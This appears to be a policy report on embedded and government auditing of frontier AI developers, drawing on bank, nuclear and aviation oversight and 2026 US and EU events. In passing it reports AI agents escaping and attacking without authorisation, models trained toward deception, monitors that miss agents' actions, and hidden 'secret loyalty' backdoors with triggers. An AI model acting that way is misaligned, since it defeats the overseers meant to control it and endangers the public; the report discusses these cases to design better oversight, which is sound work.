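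The small number of developers also means that a 20% rate of back-checks would be too low, since six audits a year would produce only about one check. Suppose a lenient report earns an auditor future work worth G, and exposure would cost the auditor L. Leniency becomes unprofitable when q × d × L is greater than G, where q is the chance of a second audit and d is the chance that the second audit exposes the leniency. If q is 20% and d is 50%, L has to be more than ten times G. If a second team examines every audit and d is still 50%, L has to be only a little more than twice G. With so few audits, it would be affordable to check at least part of every one.

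A government could also reward auditors for good work, but it has to choose the reward carefully. Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, modelled a market of 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, in which everyone tends to copy strategies that pay well. Thorough auditors have higher costs than careless ones, and the government can't tell them apart. If it pays auditors mainly for catching unsafe behaviour, companies that face thorough auditors behave safely, so those auditors catch nobody, lose money and stop being thorough.

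Bova et al. recommend paying all auditors except those who miss unsafe behaviour they should have found. The bonus in Gujarat was similar in that it rewarded auditors for agreeing with a second measurement, whatever that measurement showed. A ban like the one in Illinois on fees that depend on the findings would have to allow for such a bonus. In Bova et al.'s model, incentives worked less well with about ten AI companies than with 50, and the real number of frontier developers is even smaller.

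### Two agencies, one bank

Many American banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, neither of which works for a client, but which have different loyalties. A law requires the two to take turns examining the bank, usually every 12 or 18 months. The schedule doesn't depend on the bank's condition, so neither supervisor's turns should systematically fall when the bank is in worse shape. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this schedule to compare how the two rated the same banks.

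Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. More banks failed where state examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones. The gap was largest in the rating of a bank's management, which depends most on the examiner's judgement, according to an earlier version of the paper (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013). Much of an embedded AI audit would also depend on the auditor's judgement.

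The researchers found that state supervisors were more lenient when the local economy was doing badly, and that some lacked money and skilled staff. They found no sign that supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. State supervisors seem to have been lenient mainly because they worried that strictness would hurt the state's economy. Staff at a national AI inspectorate could have a similar worry, even though they are public employees, if their government depended on AI companies for growth or for an advantage over another country.

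### What happened when supervisors left

Even a supervisor with some sympathy for a bank may be much better than none. In 1983, the federal body that supervised savings and loan associations (lenders that mostly financed homes) in five southern states moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of its supervisory staff resigned rather than move. Only eleven people went to Dallas, nine of them clerical or administrative staff.

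Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, found that lenders in the region responded by taking more risks, and that more of them failed. In the working paper (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017), risky property investments rose by up to five percentage points as a share of the lenders' assets. Two years later, examiners arrived from other parts of the country, and the extra risk-taking stopped. Commercial banks in the same states had a different supervisor and showed no such pattern, so the local economy is an unlikely explanation.

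The paper also cites a study that used the opening and closing of supervisors' field offices to examine the effects of distance. It found that banks farther from their supervisor borrowed more heavily and were more likely to fail. This is some evidence for physical closeness, though having an office nearby differs from working inside the bank.

Remote supervision has value too. Bisetti (2019), in *The Value of Regulators as Monitors*, found that when the Federal Reserve unexpectedly reduced its off-site supervision of small banks, the banks' market value fell by 7% relative to the book value of their equity. Owners had to spend more on monitoring their managers, and the managers took more for themselves. Investors in an AI company might also gain from an outside auditor, even if its managers found the auditor a nuisance.

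*Bank Supervision*, a review by Hirtle and Kovner (2020), likewise concludes that more intensive supervision reduces risk-taking. But the slides for *Supervising failing banks* (2026) describe the effectiveness of supervision as hotly debated, and list critics who think supervisors miss risks or act too late. Most of this research measures how much supervision banks receive, not whether examiners become friendlier to a bank over time.

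### The recordings from the New York Fed

In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises several of the largest American banks, asked the finance professor David Beim to find out why it had failed to see the financial crisis coming. According to ProPublica, he found that examiners deferred to the banks and were afraid to contradict their own managers, and that layers of review weakened the examiners' findings. One supervisor told Beim he had seen "the capture set in" within three weeks of starting the job.

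The New York Fed then hired more specialists to work inside the largest banks. One of them, the lawyer Carmen Segarra, joined the team at Goldman Sachs in late 2011. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings before the New York Fed fired her after seven months. In one meeting, her boss spent 40 minutes trying to get her to withdraw her finding that Goldman lacked a policy on conflicts of interest. She refused, but offered to accept being overruled once she had submitted the finding.

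In another meeting, the team discussed a deal between Goldman and a Spanish bank that the team's leader considered legal but shady. An examiner worried that tough questions might discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals in the future, although the law required Goldman to answer the New York Fed's questions.

Segarra sued, saying the New York Fed had punished her for refusing to change her finding. The New York Fed said it had fired her solely for poor performance and denied the allegations about its supervision. A judge threw out her case without deciding who was right. ProPublica's *Secret Tapes Hint at Turmoil in New York Fed Team Monitoring JPMorgan* describes similar frustration at another bank, where some embedded examiners asked for transfers. American Banker reported that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, later urged the Federal Reserve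 to do more to prevent regulatory capture.

The recordings come from one team and from a person in dispute with her employer, so they can't show how common such behaviour was. Beim's interviews with dozens of employees are broader evidence, and they suggest that daily contact was only part of the problem. Beim thought it natural to want good relations with people one sees every day, but managers at the New York Fed also pressed staff to soften findings. An AI evaluator could have the same trouble if its senior staff were anxious to keep a developer's goodwill. It could protect its junior auditors by recording each person's findings before managers edit them, and the reasons for any change.

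### How long should a resident stay?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has tried for decades to keep its resident inspectors, who work at nuclear plants, from becoming too attached to the plants. It discourages them from attending social events with plant employees and makes them disclose existing relationships with plant staff (NRC, 2022). It also requires each of them to spend at least one week a year inspecting another site, expressly to keep them objective (NRC, 2026).

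The commission limits how long inspectors can stay at one plant, but it has twice relaxed the limit. The NRC (1997) thought the five-year limit then in force had helped inspectors stay objective, but it was already planning to try seven years to balance objectivity against experience. Seven years became the rule, and in September 2025 the commissioners approved an increase to ten, as NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025) records. The reason was a shortage of inspectors. Commissioner Hanson (2025) wrote that making inspectors move at least every seven years made the posts hard to fill and keep filled.

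None of these documents measures whether inspectors miss more in their ninth year at a plant than in their second. They show how a staff shortage can erode a safeguard, even at an agency that has stationed inspectors at plants since 1978. The staff shortage is worse in AI, so a strict limit on auditors' terms might not last long. The yearly week at another site would be easier to keep, but AI companies compete more fiercely than nuclear plants do, and a developer might object to a visit from an auditor who normally works at a rival. The auditor could instead spend the week at the government's own testing institute, comparing findings with other teams.

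### The Boeing 737 MAX

Stein and colleagues count aircraft certification among the fields where public bodies are most involved in audits. But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also authorises some employees of aircraft manufacturers to check designs on its behalf. Although these employees at Boeing had a duty to represent the FAA, Boeing paid them and they reported to Boeing managers.

The 737 MAX had a system called MCAS that could automatically push the plane's nose down. During development, Boeing made the system more powerful and let it act on data from a single sensor. Faulty sensor data triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

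In its final report in 2020, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing knew before the crashes that a test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly. The pilot had considered the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had felt undue pressure. Congress responded with a law that requires the FAA to approve each representative and forbids manufacturers to interfere with their work.

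These representatives were in a weaker position than an embedded auditor from METR or a government agency would be, because Boeing controlled their pay and careers. The nearest equivalent in AI is a developer's own safety team. If a government accepts that team's results without repeating any of the tests, it relies on the developer's employees much as the FAA relied on Boeing's. An outside auditor would avoid some of this pressure, but might still miss a late change to a system if the company didn't mention it. Audit terms should therefore require the company to report any important change it makes after the auditors have examined the system.

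### Access as a form of payment

METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has disclosed that access to unreleased models and free computing give it a reason to stay on friendly terms with them, NPR reports. It also works out of a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and some people directly involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with staff at AI companies. An evaluator can therefore refuse companies' money and still have other ties to them. These disclosures don't show that METR softened its findings, and it has criticised Anthropic's risk reports, for example.

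A developer can also limit an evaluation without trying to influence its conclusions. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before release. It narrowed its plans and then received only four. The guideline in AEF-1, the voluntary standard for evaluators, is that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators accept such terms because the companies have all the bargaining power. A shorter test is likely to find fewer problems, which can help the developer even if the report is honest.

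Accenture has a more conventional conflict of interest. It supplies embedded evaluators to Anthropic and, according to NPR, also works with another part of the company to promote Anthropic's products to businesses. The press releases about the evaluation did not mention this second role. Even if Accenture keeps the two jobs separate, a damaging audit could hurt sales of products it helps promote.

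### The Forum's minimum conditions

On 18 September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published an open letter setting out what it thinks a credible embedded evaluation needs. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the heads of several evaluators. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

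1. Evaluators are independent of the developer and keep full editorial control. No AI company owns or governs them, they do no other significant business with the developer, and their pay doesn't depend on their findings.
2. Each developer takes in several evaluators with different expertise, and encourages them to report where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the developer's board. The developer may remove only material that would harm certain important interests, such as security or privacy, and has limited time to do so.
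4. The developer can't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether by suing them or by causing them to lose their funding.
5. Evaluators have access equivalent to that of senior employees who do similar risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

These conditions are stricter than the agreements that followed. Accenture's other work for Anthropic, if significant, seems to conflict with the first condition. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI falls short of two conditions, because it gives Transluce less access than an employee has and bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's chief executive and its head of governance, who also chairs the Forum, had signed the letter in a personal capacity. They may have decided that a limited first assessment was better than none, which is reasonable but also supports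 Kokotajlo's point about bargaining power.

Some signatories run organisations that would get more work if developers followed the letter. This is a reason for caution about its call for several evaluators, but not about its ban on other business with the developer, which would cost evaluators money. The letter's conditions are also easy for an outsider to check against a published agreement, so they could form the basis of a legal standard.

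### OpenAI dismisses three employees

In October 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI had fired three employees. A spokesperson said the three had broken the company's rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators.

Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to him or to evaluators. He feared OpenAI would cut corners on safety as a result. OpenAI disputed this description and said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them. It announced the first agreements in November.

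The two accounts could both be true. A message to an evaluator can contain sensitive information, so OpenAI may have been enforcing a real rule and punishing contact with evaluators at the same time. Without seeing the messages and the rules, outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could make employees more cautious with the auditors who arrived later. Much of the case for placing auditors inside a company depends on employees mentioning problems without first asking a lawyer. The Forum's conditions include private conversations with staff, but they explicitly protect only the evaluators from retaliation. A developer could fill this gap by promising in writing that employees may answer any question within the scope of the audit. The auditor's duty of confidentiality would then protect the company's secrets.

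### Rotation and cooling-off periods

Rotation alone has a weak record. Gujarat already had a three-year limit when nearly a third of readings were falsely reassuring, and the New York Fed typically moved its examiners every few years. A new auditor has the same reasons to please the client, and a new examiner joins the same office culture.

Rotation may still help against personal attachment, and the team need not lose much experience if the evaluator staggers the changes. Suppose a team of 12 replaces four members each year. Nobody stays longer than three years, but at any time eight people have already spent at least a few months at the company. The NRC typically plans about three months of overlap between a departing inspector and a replacement, which would also be sensible here. Choosing new members is more awkward, because someone who has just left a team at a rival company knows that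 company's secrets. There are only about six developers to move between, so some auditors would need to spend time at headquarters between postings.

Cooling-off periods temporarily bar auditors from taking a job at a company they have assessed. They are meant to stop auditors from softening a report in the hope of a job offer. The bank study found no sign of that motive, but it examined why state examiners were more lenient than federal ones, so it would have missed a temptation that affected both groups equally. AI companies also pay far more than evaluators do, which makes the temptation stronger. A short ban of six months or a year, with pay, seems justified both to reduce this temptation and to protect trade secrets.

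A similar ban on hiring people from AI companies would do more harm. Two of AISI's leaders used to lead teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and an evaluator that refused such people would lose much of its expertise. A better rule would keep recruits off audits of their former employer for a couple of years and make them sell any shares in it. They could audit other companies in the meantime.

### Random assignment and pooled payment

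The Gujarat trial is the best evidence for any of these remedies, but it tested assignment and payment together, so AI policy should probably combine them too. An independent body should run the common fund, choose each company's auditor and set a fee that covers the cost of a thorough audit.

Purely random assignment suits a market with dozens of interchangeable firms. In AI, one evaluator may be the only one with experience of a particular danger, and another may have a conflict with a particular developer. The independent body could first list the evaluators who are qualified and free of serious conflicts for a given audit, then pick one at random. Even if only one evaluator qualified, the developer would not have made the choice. Random selection could play a larger part in deciding which systems, logs or weeks the auditors examine, because those choices don't depend on the number of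 evaluators. If a developer didn't know which week's alerts an auditor would read, it would have to handle every week's alerts properly.

Even with pooled payment, evaluators would depend on developers for access. A developer could give an evaluator that criticized it less time, fewer models or slower replies the next year. To prevent this, the body that assigns auditors should also set the minimum access and length for each audit.

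### Several evaluators at once

Having several evaluators makes it harder for one lenient report to decide the outcome. The bank study gives this some support. State and federal supervisors used to examine the same bank every period, and Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision became more lenient once the law had them alternate. But the earlier strictness may have come from the stricter supervisor always being present rather than from having two supervisors. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that sharing oversight can reduce the stricter supervisor's control.

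OpenAI's four assessors provide little of this protection because each has a different task. If Apollo is too generous about training incentives, Transluce's review of alignment tests is unlikely to reveal it. Stronger protection would require at least two teams to examine the same question separately and write down their conclusions before comparing them.

The two teams should also have different ties. Evaluators who share an office, friends or former employers may make the same allowances for a company, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence. A government team and a private one would make a better pair, because the private team has more reason to keep the developer's goodwill and the government team has more reason to worry about the national economy. A second team increases the risk of a leak. But for many questions it could follow the same security rules and work from the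 checkpoints, logs and interview notes the first team collected, instead of repeating the whole visit.

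## Who sees the findings, and who can act on them

Even if two teams agree that a model is dangerous, their report protects nobody until it reaches people who can act on it. The developer has to repair the model or hold it back, and the owners of vulnerable computers have to patch them. In 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI and other developers disclosed further escapes by their agents, often weeks or months after the event and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them, according to *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (CNA). Over the same months, the US government took more control of test results and model releases.

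### Washington from April to October 2026

In April the Trump administration chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI, and then dropped him. Representative Ro Khanna wrote in a letter from the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) that Burns had held the job for four days and that many people blamed his removal on the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* relayed a different account, that the Commerce Department changed its mind while he was still joining. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* said the appointment had always been temporary, but Khanna cited reports that the White House had forced Fall out too.

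Trump was due to sign an executive order on voluntary testing in late May, but he called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that David Sacks had phoned Trump that morning to raise a common industry worry that voluntary review could lead to mandatory licensing. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which had a shorter testing period than the version planned for May.

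Days later, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Republican Senator Ted Budd objected in a letter that CAISI's public work had helped businesses avoid insecure Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The ban was not total, since CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment in July of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks during their tests. But Khanna's letter cites reports that CAISI had left propaganda and censorship out of its latest evaluations of Chinese models, although the administration had told it to study both in its own AI plan.

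On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* describes the order as a ban on releasing them to any foreign national. Americans lost access too, probably because a company that serves the public can't easily tell which of its users are foreign nationals. Access was restored on 1 July, after 19 days.

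OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still off the market. On 26 June it offered the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and gave the government their names. Sam Altman told users that OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release.

The administration finished its testing framework in early August but did not disclose the measures it would use or what companies would have to report, according to Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* (2026). The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release it.

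In October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report security incidents involving their models. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The task force called reporting a national security duty, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* found no description of how it would check compliance or punish companies that did not report. The task force did not discuss new laws at its first meeting, according to UA.News' *Trump task force to commission report on AI risks*. By 12 November its vice chair had described progress on national reporting standards.

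### Is it a licensing system?

The administration argues that defenders need a model with unusual hacking skill before attackers get one, and that the test questions must stay secret. Commerce's new testing agreements in May had already marked a sharp change for an administration that had put fast innovation first, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The June order explicitly states that it does not create a compulsory licence.

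In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that the disclaimer no longer means much. He notes that the export-control order came ten days after Trump signed the disclaimer, and that OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. A developer in that position can't treat a government request as optional. Nobody outside the government knows what standard a model has to meet, and a company that disagrees with a decision has no clear way to appeal.

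Officials have a lot of room for abuse. Conner imagines them secretly naming the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, a trusted partner with early access to a model before an election. A president could also hold back one company's model while letting through one from a rival in which his family had invested. Conner offers no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would find it hard to tell under the present secrecy. He has particular reason to worry about Anthropic's treatment, because the administration has been fighting in court since February to designate the company a "supply chain risk".

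Two episodes do not establish a system, and Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But a government that can hold back a model, and has made a competitor ask permission, has the main power of a licensing authority without the published rules that would let a company plan or a court review a decision. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned before the June events that dropping the order would leave government access to be arranged through back channels, with terms set case by case. Those channels remained even though Trump eventually signed an order.

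De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, shows how the government could publish rules without giving away its tests. For decades, export regulations have stated how strong an encryption product or how fast a processor must be before controls apply, while officials have kept their assessment methods classified. An AI rule could likewise name the kinds of ability that trigger a review. It could also use training computation as a first screen, but this is a poor measure of risk by itself because developers can add dangerous abilities later with little extra computation.

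De Mooy would set a maximum length for each review, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and stated its reasons. Each review would end in one of a few defined decisions, from approval to restriction, with a written explanation and a right of appeal to another authority. The public would see yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. Officials would also have to explain how they choose organisations for early access, which about 100 had by August without any published criteria.

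Release by default protects a developer from an official who does nothing. But it also gives a developer a reason to supply a broken interface or answer questions slowly until the review period runs out. The period should therefore start only when the testers have working access, and pause if they lose it.

### When Britain had to wait

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until US agencies had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes his explanation that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

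Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving Britain's AISI access, the first time it had left the institute out of testing before release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model. AISI was, however, able to test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

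The administration then dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). A head start of a week or two for US agencies would have been easy to defend, but one with no time limit could have stopped AISI from testing models before release, because Britain relies on companies that another government can pressure.

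It would also have deprived Americans of a source of information. CAISI was reportedly under orders not to publish, but AISI was still reporting unwelcome results about American models, such as GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks in simulations. A second government that tests the same models can publish findings the first would rather withhold, provided the first can't cut off its access.

### What OpenAI's assessors can publish

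Private evaluators can publish without a president's permission, but they must keep to their contracts. Transluce controls the text of its report on OpenAI, though OpenAI can read it in advance and ask for the removal of trade secrets and other non-public information. Transluce can then tell readers if the cuts seriously affected its conclusions.

Apollo has similar terms. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Under another rule, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what an employee said in an interview unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact independently. Suppose an engineer says that her team switched off a monitor for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report the gap. If it doesn't, and OpenAI refuses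 to confirm the story, Apollo can't repeat what the engineer said, but it can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

This keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of a public report, but it also gives the company a say over testimony against it. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved for interviews approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a serious complaint may decide approaching Apollo isn't worth the risk.

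*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Computer security researchers often agree to such delays, because publishing a working attack before the repair helps criminals. A stranger can't readily exploit a finding that training rewarded deception, so there is less reason to delay publishing it. A contract could delay publication of dangerous technical details for a fixed period and let the assessor publish the general conclusion sooner.

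When evidence has to stay secret, an assessor can at least explain what it was not allowed to see or publish. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the agreement with OpenAI. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI understood the whole assessment to cover "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

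OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and was trying to influence ongoing talks. Chen said assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, including its transcripts and monitors, and to staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), neither side identified a particular request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell exactly where the limit lies. The researchers at Nightingale expect Apollo to have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

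Meinke's freedom to complain is valuable because a company that advertises outside scrutiny has to answer him in public, but that freedom doesn't give Apollo any more data.

### From the assessor to the board

An assessor with an urgent finding may not be able to wait for a report. Under Transluce's terms, disputes about access or redactions go first to a contact at OpenAI, and can then go to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly.

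The committee, which will see Transluce's full findings, is a better recipient than most boards would be. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure in 2025, they obtained a promise that directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in safety decisions, as the critics' group Not For Private Gain (2026) explains. The committee can also halt a release. But its members serve the organisation they would be restraining, and outsiders may never learn how they responded to a warning.

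Transluce's published terms do not provide for reporting findings to a government agency. Charnock and colleagues would eventually send unresolved problems to one, and Leicht wants evaluators to be able to contact officials directly. A contract could allow the assessor to take a serious finding to a named agency if the company had not dealt with it within, say, ten days. The agency would need a duty to reply and staff with the right clearances.

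### The power to demand access or stop a release

European officials have stronger legal powers than American ones. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model if the information from the company is not enough to judge compliance. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. It may appoint experts who are independent of AI providers to do the work, and it can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code.

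If the evaluation finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw or recall it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Four months later, it is too early to tell how readily the Commission will use its powers.

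The EU's rules matter to American companies because few would want to give up European customers. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both the EU's Code of Practice and a California law on frontier AI. But the EU AI Act's duties apply mainly to models that companies place on the European market, so a model that a developer keeps for its own research may not be covered.

In the United States, the testing agreements with CAISI and the procedure in Executive Order 14409 are voluntary. Export controls can keep a model from the public, but they were not designed for testing it. Several bills would change this. The FRONTIER Act would require assessments by licensed verifiers, and Lori Trahan's proposed changes would let officials order repairs. The AI Incident Reporting Act, described by De Mooy, would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders and committees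 about serious incidents reported to it. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to have to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, so that officials can see earlier what is being built (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

Support for compulsory testing crosses party lines. Shortly before Trump cancelled the May ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in his movement urged the president to require testing. Conner, on the other side of politics, thinks Congress may need to give presidents clear power to restrict a model temporarily. He would attach conditions, including public disclosure and access to the courts, and perhaps let Congress overrule the president.

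| Arrangement | Can it compel access? | Can it stop a release? | Who learns the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary US testing | No | Only by persuasion | The government, usually the developer, sometimes the public |
| US export controls | Not designed for this | Yes, as in June 2026 | The company; officials may keep their reasons secret |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for models on the EU market | Yes, within the EU | The Commission and the company, with confidentiality rules |
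| OpenAI's embedded assessments | No; OpenAI decides what to provide | Only OpenAI's management or board can | OpenAI, and the public after redactions |

The main advantage of voluntary arrangements is speed. CAISI and AISI were testing unreleased models long before any legislature could have agreed on a compulsory system. Companies that trust the testers may also share more than a law would require. But the events of 2026 suggest that a government without enough legal powers will not always settle for cooperation. It may use whatever law is available, such as export controls, which are an imprecise way to deal with a faulty safeguard.

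State officials can act after harm has occurred. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can reveal internal records, but it is too slow to stop a release.

### Would a government test for loyalty to itself?

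A government that controls the tests also chooses what to look for. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* argues that an executive branch will test models for loyalty to a foreign state or to their developer, but has little reason to look for loyalty to itself. A "secret loyalty" is a hidden aim, trained into a model, to advance someone's interests whenever the chance arises. A model with one might ignore evidence against an official when analysing intelligence, or give the president's preferred policy the best arguments in a memo for Congress.

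The US government has a great deal of influence over AI companies. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with four of them, each worth up to $200 million. The Commerce Department controls licences for chip exports, and other agencies enforce competition law and decide which products officials may use. A company's managers can guess what the people testing their model would like to see and train that bias into it without being ordered to.

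There is no evidence that any administration has planted such a loyalty, and doing so would require the help or silence of engineers, some of whom might talk. But the incentive is a good reason to have someone outside the administration check. The Foundation for American Innovation proposes an evaluator in the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, or in a new body with similar protection. The evaluator would have a legal right to test the models that government offices use, and would report to Congress and publish what it could.

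A simple test would give a model pairs of requests that differ only in the official or party they name, such as two summaries of the same allegation. A consistent difference in the responses would reveal a crude bias. But a backdoor can stay inactive until a particular word or date appears, and testers who don't know the trigger may never find it. In one experiment the foundation describes, researchers gave a model a hidden goal. The auditors who found it had access to the model's weights and training data, while the team that could only question the model failed.

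The Government Accountability Office would therefore need deep access, which the companies might resist, and specialists, whom CAISI already struggles to hire. Members of Congress from the president's party might not want the answer either. Embedded private auditors could do part of the work sooner, since Apollo is already studying whether training rewards hidden aims. AISI has its own reason to check that American models don't secretly favour Washington, but the September request showed how easily it could lose access to the newest models. Developers might welcome such an audit, because a company whose models are regularly searched for backdoors can tell an official who asks for a backdoor that auditors would find it.

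### One finding on three routes

Suppose that three weeks before a new model's release, a tester finds that it can reliably break into the software that controls pumps at hundreds of water utilities.

If the tester works for the NSA or CAISI, the government can warn CISA the same day, and CISA can alert the software's maker and the utilities. The developer may hear less, because under the executive order, as Budd describes it, the NSA's director decides when to share such an assessment with developers and researchers. The government can ask the company to wait until the utilities have patched their systems. If the company refuses, officials have to persuade it or find a legal power that applies. The public may learn nothing, in which case outsiders can't check whether officials exaggerated the danger, or ignored it to help a favoured company.

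An embedded private auditor on terms like Transluce's would take the finding to the company and, if managers did nothing, to the board committee, which could stop the release. The auditor might also discover that the company's own agents were already using the model with an open internet connection, which the government's testers would probably miss. But the utilities would depend on the company to warn them. A public inspector in the same office could tell the company and a government agency at once.

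An outside evaluator under contract would tell the developer, wait for a fix and then publish a report without the details of the attack. If the company followed the EU Code, it would also have to send the Commission a report on the model, including any available reports from outside evaluators. In the United States, whether CISA heard in time would depend on the contract and the company's goodwill. Several evaluators might know about the danger and all be forbidden to disclose it.

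A comparable case arose at the end of 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in cryptography, the methods that keep messages and payments secret, and told the US government. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that three federal offices issued a joint statement in early December, and that eight companies joined the government in urging a quick move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The public learned what to do but not how the attacks worked. The New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research. On 5 December the companies announced restrictions on access to the findings, but no pause.

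That finding spread quickly because the companies wanted to report it, and because the government had experts who understood it and could tell others how to respond. A finding that embarrasses the developer spreads less easily. Suppose the tester learns that the company's monitors miss most of what its agents do. No utility can patch that, and CISA has no one to warn. Even if someone told the government, it could not order a repair under the voluntary agreements. The embedded auditor is the most likely to discover such a problem, but under OpenAI's present terms can report it no higher than the company's board.

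## Dividing the work among the three

No single body can do all the important checks. A government that wants to use its own weapons expertise and also see inside a company's systems has to combine the options, so it needs a way to divide the work. Researchers have published two methods for doing this, and several proposals in Washington already combine public testers with private auditors.

### Lessons from nine kinds of audit

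Stein and colleagues based their method on nine kinds of audit, mostly American. These cover civil aircraft, radio devices, company accounts, risk ratings of securities, medical software, large online platforms, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. The researchers divided each audit into three tasks (designing it, collecting evidence and judging the evidence) and recorded who performed each task.

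Public bodies did more of the work in industries with only a few large firms and where an audit was what the paper calls critical. An audit is more critical if a failure could badly hurt outsiders, the risk is poorly understood, checking the company's claims is expensive, or the audit exposes sensitive information.

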